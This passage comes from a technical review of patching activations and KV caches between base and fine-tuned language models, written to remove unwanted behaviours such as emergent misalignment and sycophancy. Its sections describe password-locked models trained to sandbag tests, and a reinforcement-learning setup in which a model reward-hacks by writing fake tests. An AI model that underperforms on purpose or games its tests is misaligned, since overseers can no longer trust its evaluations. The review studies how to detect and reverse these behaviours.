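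Patching the reply as well as the prompt can damage the model's output. On the parsing task, when fine-tuned models read the base model's cache throughout, 17% of replies from Qwen2.5, 34% from Llama and 41% from Qwen3.5 fell into loops, repeating a label or a closing bracket. This is likely because the base model never learned the labels, which come from a scheme of 117 intents and 77 slots. The fine-tuned weights can still write a label, but they have to keep track of the unfinished tree through the base model's representation of it. Part of the drop in parsing accuracy therefore comes from this breakdown and shouldn't be counted as the removal of a behaviour. Loops were largely absent on the other tasks, and a judge model gave patched replies on the convention and sycophancy tasks about the same coherence scores as unpatched ones.

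### Which tokens carry the behaviour

To find the positions responsible, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured how the recipient's predictions changed. They kept the text fixed, using replies written by the donor. If the patch covers the first $k$ tokens, the score is

$$s(k) = \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{base}}(k)}{\bar{D}_{\text{base}}(k) + \bar{D}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(k)}$$

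where each $\bar{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the patched model's next-token predictions to those of one intact model. A score of 0 means that the patched model predicts like the base model, and 1 that it predicts like the fine-tuned one. The score can mislead when a patch moves the predictions away from both models. If they end up equally far from each, $s$ is 0.5, which looks like half a transfer.

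In Qwen2.5, a few positions accounted for most of the change. When the fine-tuned cache replaced the base model's, the score for several conventions and for two of the three misalignment tasks rose quickly within the system prompt, especially at the chat template's markers and the tokens that spell the model's name. The user's message added almost nothing. The template tokens between that message and the reply raised the score further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. Much of this increase came from the last prompt token, which is why including that token matters so much for misalignment. In the repair direction, similar positions mattered, but more of the effect came from the end of the prompt.

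Qwen3.5 runs without a system prompt by default. In that setting, the few template tokens after the user's message produced nearly all of the shift. These tokens include an empty block where the model's reasoning would go. Even with the fine-tuned cache covering everything up to the end of the user's message, the base model scored only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions. With the base cache over the same span, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.98 to 1.00.

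These influential tokens are the same in every training example. Fine-tuning apparently changes how the model represents them, and these representations affect everything it generates afterwards.

These sweeps don't show which layers of the cache matter for a fine-tuned behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They gave one Llama-3.1-8B model two system prompts, one describing a terse nurse and the other an anxious programming student, and moved the student's cache into the nurse's conversation. Replacing layers 9 to 20 of 32 produced 15.5 of the student's characteristic phrases per 100 words while keeping the vocabulary varied. Replacing every layer produced 24.8, but with more repetition, such as "three months, three months, three months".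 Replacing only early layers had no effect on the persona, and replacing only late layers produced the most repetitive text.

A cache repair might therefore do less harm if limited to the middle layers. But the test used ten short replies to a single question, and the transplanted cache came from a different reply, so the model was attending to words it had not written. This mismatch may explain some of the repetition. In a control with identical text in both runs, the model's internal state still moved towards the student persona.

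### Restoring only the tokens before the user's message

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, tests a narrower repair. According to Loos and Eberle, the researchers restored the base model's keys and values at all positions before the user's query in misaligned fine-tuned models, which made the models aligned again. The same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. The hypothesis is that narrow training changes how the model represents the tokens before the query, which are shared across conversations, and that the learned behaviour then "piggybacks" on them into conversations about unrelated subjects.

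This result is informative because the patch can't carry any information about the user's question or what a good answer would be. In a transformer, keys and values depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so those before the question are the same for every question asked under the same system prompt. The patch therefore replaces one fixed prefix with another, much as an edit to the system prompt would. In the repair with 17 restored attention heads, by contrast, the base model had processed each medical question.

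The researchers also applied the finding to fine-tuning by adding a penalty that keeps the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's. This reduced the unwanted generalisation. The penalty requires only a list of template positions, whereas *BLOCK-EM*'s had to target 20 features chosen for their connection with misalignment.

The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues explains why the best position differs between models. Its single-layer patches linked narrow behaviours to the tokens before the user's message and broad ones to the assistant header. The paper defines narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the system prompt used in training minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, a Qwen3-4B model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

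Across 120 fine-tuned models, the researchers could partly predict narrowness before training. For each system prompt, they averaged the base model's states at the last input token over 10,000 web texts, then measured the distance from the average with no added system prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with a mean correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers interpret the state without an added prompt as a default persona that all contexts share. They think training that changes this persona affects every context, while training in an unusual role mostly affects that role. Training under other prompts gave an average narrowness of 63.5 points, but only 4.8 when the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt.

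Emergent misalignment is broad, and broad behaviours have been linked to the assistant header, which seems to conflict with a repair that directly changes only the tokens before the query. But a cache patch is a stronger intervention because it restores all layers instead of one, and it also changes the assistant header's state, since the header attends to the restored tokens. The choice of model also matters. In Qwen3.5 without a system prompt, restoring even the user's message left the fine-tuned model's predictions almost unchanged, so a patch that stops before that message would probably have very little effect.

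Zhao and colleagues propose a penalty that acts on the model's outputs instead of its cache. During training, it keeps the model's predictions without a system prompt close to the original model's. In the goblin model, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could get full reward by writing a fake test. Ordinary training raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. With the penalty, accuracy was 44.2% and the model cheated in 0.2% of its answers. A standard penalty on departures from the original model also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

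### Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning

Loos and Eberle obtained the results so far with LoRA at a low learning rate. They varied the training setup mainly for the German task on Qwen2.5, leaving the last prompt token unpatched. At learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it read the base model's cache. At $10^{-4}$, 64% of its replies were still in German, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 86% were. Refusal of harmless requests persisted in 100% of replies at $10^{-4}$. Misalignment also tended to persist more often at higher learning rates, but this trend was less clear and the uncertainty was wide.

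Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern at lower learning rates. German persisted in 11% of replies at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, about 60% at $10^{-5}$ and 97% at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying these learning rates by 7.7, a factor fitted to the same data, made the curve nearly match LoRA's. Training only the matrices that LoRA adapts, but with unrestricted updates, gave almost the same result as training every parameter. The difference from LoRA therefore comes from the form of the update and has little to do with which parameters are trained.

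Raising the LoRA rank alone did not reproduce full fine-tuning. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the behaviour disappeared at every rank from 1 to 512 when the base model's cache was restored. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it persisted in 10 to 17% of replies for ranks up to 8 and in 65% at rank 512. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that LoRA did not approach full fine-tuning as the rank rose.

Patching in the opposite direction was much less sensitive to the learning rate. With the LoRA models' cache, the base model answered in German in 78 to 97% of replies at every learning rate tested for a full pass. Heavier training thus usually left the signal in the cache and added a second way to produce the behaviour, through the weights used during generation. The signal weakened only at the highest rates. After full fine-tuning at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the cache produced German in 21% of the base model's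 replies, although the fine-tuned model almost always answered in German.

In a wider test at $10^{-5}$, with six tasks on Qwen2.5 and Llama, restoring the prompt cache did not reliably remove most behaviours that full fine-tuning had taught. The conventions persisted in 62 to 100% of replies and sycophancy in 45 to 80%. The patch did remove most of the misalignment, which fell from between 5 and 8% to at most 2%. Yet putting the cache of these fully fine-tuned models into the base model produced at most 1% misalignment. Misalignment here seems to need both the changed cache and the changed weights, in which case restoring either would suppress it. Because the rates are so low, a larger test is needed to confirm this.

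### Steering signal or training artefact

These experiments may show that fine-tuning writes a steering signal into template tokens. The signal could also be an artefact of light LoRA training on a fixed template. Both readings can be true, since a signal can be real in the models tested and still depend on how researchers trained them, but they lead to different predictions for other models.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for the artefact reading. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each version and its original on ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Even on this unrelated text, the difference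 revealed the subject of the training. A language model given this information identified the broad training objective for 91% of the versions after asking each model at most five questions. Without the information, it identified the objective for 39%, even with up to 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. When all examples share a theme, a model can lower its training loss by representing that theme constantly. Removing the trace made the models worse on their training data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts markedly weakened the trace, and larger shares of unrelated text mostly removed it, but in some models the mixing also weakened what training was meant to teach. Broad chat training left little or no trace. If the signal in the cache has the same origin, it would be weaker in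 commercial models trained on varied data. The mixing experiments used models trained on false facts, so they don't show what would happen to misalignment.

The results of the weight-grafting experiments on film facts also depended on training. When Nief and colleagues trained less aggressively and added unrelated texts, the overall pattern was the same, but fine-tuned weights at only the actor's name or only the last token recovered less of the new knowledge. Heavier training again seems to create two routes that each work without the other.

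But light training is probably not the whole explanation. Loos and Eberle cite research on ordinary chat models in which using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens, and base activations everywhere else, recovered much of the chat model's output distribution. Other researchers found that aligned models' safety decisions depend largely on the template region. Broad training can therefore also make template tokens important, even if it leaves no readable trace on web text, which contains no template. Loos and Eberle caution that finding the same positions does not prove the mechanism is the same.

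The steering account is also incomplete, because misalignment depends on what the user asks. Li and colleagues could predict how harmful the replies would be from the prompt's content, even after paraphrasing the prompt or appending random tokens. A signal before the query is the same for every question, so later computation must respond to it differently for different questions. Some of that computation may happen at the template tokens after the user's message, which can attend to the question and mattered most for the dispositions.

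Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice with an arbitrary system message in every example, such as a session number. Under other system prompts, the models still gave misaligned answers to general questions in 28 to 49% of cases. A signal confined to the training message's tokens would have disappeared when the message was replaced, so the behaviour must also have reached the shared template tokens or the weights used during generation. Adding the penalty on behaviour without a system prompt lowered these rates to between 2 and 5%, while misalignment under the original message stayed at about 60% or above.

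A more direct test would be to train a model on a single dataset that varies the system prompt and template, or mixes in unrelated conversations, and then restore the base model's cache. If misalignment persisted, cache patching would repair only models trained on a fixed template. Neither Loos and Eberle nor Zhao and colleagues patched a model trained this way.

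## Replacing only one direction or a few

Restoring whole states, heads or cache entries also discards any useful changes that fine-tuning made in the same places. If a fault depends on only a few directions in the residual stream, an experimenter could restore the state along those directions and keep the rest of the fine-tuned state.

### Adding, zeroing and setting a coordinate

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, usually a contrast direction, which is the normalised difference between the mean activations in two conditions. A state $h$ has a coordinate along $v$, the dot product $h \cdot v$, which is a single number. The experimenter removes this coordinate and writes in a reference value $t$:

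$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

The part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. Zeroing, or directional ablation, is the special case $t = 0$. Steering, a more common method, instead adds a fixed multiple of $v$ to every state, whatever the state's coordinate along $v$.

For example, take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The coordinate is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. If the reference value is 10, the formula adds $8v = (4.8, 6.4)$ and gives $(6.8, 7.4)$, whose coordinate is 10. For this state, steering with $8v$ gives the same result, but for other states it does not:

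| Coordinate before | After adding $8v$ | After zeroing | After setting to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 0 | 10 |

The state in the last row already has the reference value, and only the set-to-reference formula leaves it unchanged. Zeroing restores the wanted condition only if that condition's value is near zero.

The reference value can come from the donor's state on the same input. It then varies from token to token, and the donor has to keep running. The value can also be an average over many inputs, which the experimenter computes once and stores. With a stored average, the donor doesn't have to run during generation, but the value contains no information about the current question.

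For several perpendicular directions, collected as the columns of a matrix $V$, the version with a running donor is

$$h[\text{recipient}] \;\leftarrow\; (I - VV^\top)\,h[\text{recipient}] + VV^\top h[\text{donor}]$$

### Finding the directions that fine-tuning changed

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* compares two ways of choosing $V$. The task was to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions correctly. A small LoRA trained on correct answers raised this to 71.9%. A second LoRA was trained only to make the model's internal representation of the numbers more regular, with no training signal from the answers, and it reached 73.3%.

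The model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, for instance, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position. Earlier research found such circles in the states after layer 18, with periods including 2, 5, 10 and 20. The second LoRA moved the starting month and the offset towards their ideal positions on these circles, and training on answers also sharpened such circles. The sharper circles may have caused the improvement.

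To test this, the researchers copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates on the eight trained planes into the base model at the last token of each question. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did about as well. In a second task, predicting where to break lines of text, copying the expected structure lowered the base model's average error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9, while the fine-tuned models' errors were 4.6 and 7.3.

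The other method requires no assumptions about what the directions represent. For each question, the researchers subtracted the base model's state from the fine-tuned model's. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these differences, then copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates along the first $k$ of them.

| Directions copied into the base model | From the LoRA trained on answers | From the LoRA trained on geometry | Random directions |
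|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 71.9% | 73.3% | |

With 16 directions replaced, the base model reached 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The unpatched base model already reaches about half of their accuracy, so the fraction of the gap recovered is lower, at 82% for the first LoRA and 88% for the second.

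The researchers also tested what the 16 directions encode. The offset accounted for 64 to 73% of the variance in the differences between the models, and the sum of month and offset accounted for 44 to 47%. But setting the coordinates to their averages for each sum raised the base model's accuracy to 62.9% and 60.5%, whereas using the averages for each offset gave 38.5% and 22.2%. The improvement therefore depended mainly on the sum. Training had apparently produced a better representation of the sum outside the planes that the second LoRA targeted.

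These patches all went from the fine-tuned model into the base model. A repair would go the other way, and copying base coordinates into the fine-tuned model along the same 16 directions would probably erase the skill. A model with both a skill and a fault would have difference directions for each, and the size of the difference doesn't distinguish them.

The setting was also favourable because the answer was a single token and each LoRA changed only one early layer, so the layers above the patch were identical in both models. The researchers computed the directions from the same questions they used for scoring, so the results don't show how well the directions would work on new questions.

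### Reference-grafting in password-locked models

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used the set-to-reference formula with a stored average in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. To create models that sandbag, they used LoRA to train eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password.

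They then tried to recover the correct answers without the password. For each layer, they averaged the last token's state over about 40 questions, once with the password and once without it. The direction $v$ was the normalised difference between the two averages, and the reference value $t$ was the average coordinate along $v$ with the password. They selected up to five layers, one at a time, each time adding the layer that brought the locked model's predictions closest to its predictions with the password. At the selected layers, they set the coordinate along $v$ to $t$ at every token.

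On held-out questions, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap in accuracy in all eleven models, about as much as further fine-tuning did. Random directions recovered at most 1% and adding noise to the model at most 3%. Zeroing the coordinate was unreliable, as a selection of the models shows:

| Model | Set to reference | Further fine-tuning | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
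| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

These are averages over three to six runs, and the effect of zeroing also varied between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of up to 43 percentage points.

Le and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold, which they measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The coordinate averaged −28 when the model was locked and +68 with the password. They moved it from the first value to the second in steps and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose and levelled off. It reached the midpoint of its rise 61% of the way to the password value (give or take 7 points over three runs), at about +31. Zero is only 29% of the way, so setting the coordinate to zero leaves the model locked.

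Accuracy climbed from 10% to 90% of its total rise over about a third of the whole distance, so a steep slope may be a better description than the sharp step they describe. They measured this in only one of the eleven models.

The threshold could also explain why an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, found that steering failed on such models. Adding $40v$ to an average locked state would move its coordinate from −28 to +12, which is not far enough. Adding $96v$ would move it to +68, the same value the formula gives. The eleven-model comparison doesn't include steering that strong, so it shows that the coordinate has to move far enough, but not that setting it works better than adding a vector of the right length.

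Grafting more layers made the results worse. With the same directions, grafting all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered 75% of the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 97% and 100% for the five selected layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, recovery fell only from 99% to 95%. Each graft gives every token the same coordinate along a direction, which deletes any other information the model stores there, so grafting more layers deletes more information. Five random layers recovered 74 to 82%, so selecting the layers helped, but most of the effect did not depend on it.

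When Le and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with only five pairs of examples, the search chose a set of layers that overlapped with the original by about 40% and worked just as well, so the five layers are not the lock's only possible location either.

The method also recovered 95 to 101% of the gap in three models trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when the prompt indicated a test. Grafting was harder with longer answers. On coding tasks, it recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three specialised programming models, but in the general-purpose Qwen3-4B it recovered 39% and reduced the model's normal performance. In three of the four runs where reinforcement learning spread the sandbagging over a freely written answer, no graft both worked and kept the text fluent.

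### Using the base model as the reference

The reference in these experiments is normally the same model in its honest state, with the same weights and only the password or another part of the prompt changed. Le and colleagues mention that a separate reference model could be used but don't test one, so their recovery rates are not evidence about patches between checkpoints.

The formula is easy to apply here. An experimenter could run both checkpoints on the same prompts, take the normalised difference between their average activations as $v$, and use the base model's average coordinate along $v$ as $t$. Zhou's rotation test suggests that a coordinate means much the same in both models. The base model would also provide a trustworthy reference, which Le and colleagues consider the hard part to get from a model that never behaves honestly on its own.

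However, the direction would be less specific, because fine-tuning can change a model's subject matter, format and skills together with the fault, whereas a password changes little besides the lock. Minder and colleagues found that the average activation difference between base and fine-tuned models reveals the training subject even on unrelated text. Setting the coordinate along this direction to the base model's value might therefore remove the trace of the subject and leave the fault in place, or remove a skill along with the fault. Prompts that provoke the fault but don't require the new skill might help to separate the fault from the skill.

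A constant may also be too crude. The password lock is close to simply on or off, so one value can work for every question. Li and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment depends on what the user asks, so patching it may require the base model's coordinate for each token, which means running both models. A constant also can't restore knowledge that fine-tuning destroyed, because the recipient can only use what its own weights still contain.

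If a behaviour changes only once the state has moved 61% of the way to the reference, a partial patch that mixes the two models' states with a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ would achieve very little, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the patch was in the wrong place. Similarly, removing a single direction from the medical-advice model closed only 26% of the gap, but setting the coordinate to the base model's value might have worked better if that value was far from zero.

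### Where a fixed direction stops working

A direction found on one set of questions usually works on others. Le and colleagues trained locks on pairs of datasets, found the direction on one and tested it on the other. Averaged over the datasets, recovery was 91 to 98%, about the same as within a single dataset. Recovery fell to between 48 and 76% when they transferred a direction between separately trained models.

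Directions did not transfer reliably between ways of inducing the behaviour. In four models, the direction for sandbagging requested by a system prompt was almost perpendicular to the direction for a trained lock. Using the prompt's direction on the trained lock recovered about 0%, and using the lock's direction on the prompted sandbagging gave low and inconsistent results. The direction from reinforcement learning was also nearly perpendicular to the one from the password lock. Li and colleagues' misalignment direction also did not transfer from an insecure-code model to a medical one. Two models with the same visible fault may need different directions, so it is safer to compute a new direction for each fine-tuned model.

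Fixed edits also failed on models trained to redirect their activations on every pass. Grafting recovered nothing in these models, and more flexible fixed corrections did no better, even when they reproduced the intended coordinate almost exactly. Le and colleagues think that later layers redirect the activations again after each correction. After patching, such models can do much better on forced choices between answers than in the text they write.

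### How a direction can work without carrying the signal

A successful one-direction patch seems to show that the model uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can be wrong. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

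Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's coordinate is $5/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the recipient's hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$, which becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5. Yet $v$ combines $h_1$, which does not affect the output, with $h_2$, which is the same for every input. Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1.

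Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence named two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model had to supply the name that occurs only once, here Mary. The researchers applied distributed alignment search in two places at the last token. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

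| What they patched | Hidden values of the layer-8 feed-forward block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Replacing the value along a single direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, although replacing all of the block's hidden values had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. Many directions have no effect on the block's output, because the matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs and must map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The researchers found similarly effective directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

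The residual stream is safer because every contribution to a token's state passes through it, so the signal cannot bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also found no direction there that has no effect on any later component. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking any result by means other than its effect on the output.

### Replies to the illusion argument

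Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that networks spread information over many directions, and that inputs naturally cause some variation in directions that later layers ignore. They therefore see a disconnected part in a useful direction as a fact about the network's geometry.

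Wu and colleagues' main example is the three-value network. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as correct, also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, $(0, 0, 1)$ would count as an illusion.

The result depends on the vector's length, which must be 1 for patching along a direction. Wu and colleagues' vector is shorter. They expect rescaling it to make the discrepancy larger, but with $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. In a network with one output, this test therefore can't distinguish the two directions, although comparing each with copying $h_1$ and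 $h_2$ completely still can.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of almost half the preference is large for a single component. In a second experiment on factual knowledge, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the first experiment, which used held-out names and sentences.

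Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's hidden values makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one, and that the feed-forward block could contain two real signals that cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every block between two communicating components, and because random weights produce the same effect.

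Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe the cancellation mathematically. Let $\Delta$ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each part of the state. For small changes, patching along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

These effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. In the three-value network, the misleading direction contributes +4, its counterpart $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes −4, and $h_3$ contributes +4. The total is +4, the correct change from 1 to 5. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign.

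The possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output responds to. If all inputs share that output direction, the largest effect of any single direction, relative to copying the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 60 degrees this is 1.5, and at 80 degrees about 3.4. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such a direction whether or not the model uses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 places in six small models where copying the whole state had no clear effect. At 4,300 of them, replacing only the directions found by distributed alignment search had a significant effect. When they changed the training objective to target the effect of copying the whole state, the excess effect largely disappeared.

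Their results make the residual stream less reassuring, because all these measurements come from it. Untrained directions did better. Outside the name-completion task, replacing only the direction given by the difference between two averages had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole state, summed over all places tested. These experiments all patched between two inputs to one model, but the formula for $e(d)$ also applies when $\Delta$ is the difference between two checkpoints.

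### Which of these results the illusion threatens

The illusion creates effects where there should be none, so it can't explain why the circular planes failed to transfer the months skill. It is also fairly unlikely to explain why the difference directions did transfer it. The researchers chose those directions by the size of the difference between the models, without training them to change the output, and accuracy approached the fine-tuned models' level from below. For the LoRA trained on answers, copying two directions gave 52.1% accuracy, slightly less than the 54.1% from copying one, which is one small sign of directions working against each other.

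In reference-grafting, the answers to held-out questions must have come from the locked models, whatever pathway the graft used, because a stored constant can't contain them. The claim that the coordinate is the model's own lock is less secure. Computing the directions as differences between averages supports it, but Le and colleagues chose the layers by their effect on the output and did not compare the graft with copying the whole state. They also wrote one value at every token, using a direction measured only at the last one, which may create states that never occur in normal use.

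The earlier experiment that copied about 20,000 feed-forward neurons from a preference-trained model is also somewhat vulnerable to this problem, because copying only some of a block's neurons can break a balance between them, as patching a single direction can. The risk is lower because the researchers ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed, not by their effect on safety.

A developer who only wants to suppress a fault might not care whether the patch uses the model's normal pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept this when the purpose of an edit is to change the model. But the patch gives a dormant direction values that ordinary inputs never produce, so its effects on other prompts are harder to predict. This risk would be greatest for a direction trained to reduce misaligned replies. A developer can check for it by also copying the base model's whole state at the same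 layer and tokens. If patching the direction reduces misaligned replies more than copying the whole state does, the extra reduction can't come from restoring the base model's behaviour.

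## Testing whether a patch repairs the model or damages it

A patch can make a fault less common by restoring the base model's behavior, or by disturbing the network so much that it can no longer produce the fault. Fluent harmful advice depends on many components working together, so almost any strong disturbance will make it rarer. We therefore can't tell from the number of misaligned replies alone whether a patch repaired the model or damaged it.

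### States that neither model produces

The layers above a patch learned to process the states that occurred in training, and a patch can easily create others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model whose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. If the disc is centred at the origin, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including patching along the difference between two averages, also produced departures from the natural states in real networks. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't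 normally use. The subspace illusion is a pernicious departure.

Patching between checkpoints makes the recipient model process combinations of activations that neither model produces alone. This happens when base-model heads write into a fine-tuned residual stream, or when some positions hold base states and others hold fine-tuned states.

Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones doesn't show whether the patch repaired the model or damaged it. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Switching the pathways off again showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through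 a hidden pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. This is probably because a hidden pathway lets a small, normal-looking change in the state change the model's choice.

Liu and Chen's own test examines the later layers instead. It keeps the neurons above the patch within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified models, the loss never exceeded a typical answer's margin for any successful full-state patch, which is mildly reassuring for residual-stream repairs. But when the planted pathways used unusual combinations of individually normal values, the test detected at most 2.6% of cases. The patches also came from the same model run on another input, not from another checkpoint.

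### How later layers respond to a patch

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The 70% estimate for compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from this study.

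*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation when the outputs of single heads were replaced on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If replacing a head's output lowers its direct contribution by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

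Part of this effect doesn't require any later component to change its output. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final state by a factor proportional to the state's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so the divisor shrinks and whatever remains is scaled up. If the correct token's logit is 15, a divisor about 2% smaller adds roughly 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. A patch that shortens the state can therefore widen the remaining gaps between logits without supplying new information.

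Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components are not reacting to damage. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They moved the signal in these neurons step by step from its normal value to the opposite value and measured how other components' contributions changed. Of the 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal. Most of these already opposed the answer in the intact model. Weakening the signal weakened their opposition, which looked like compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies measured different components and tasks.

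A patch's effect on the component it replaces can differ greatly from its effect on the reply. Later layers can partly cancel a useful repair, and overwriting a component that was suppressing the fault would make the fault worse. Judging a patch by the finished text is safer because the text reflects the effects of every later layer.

### Scores that reward damage

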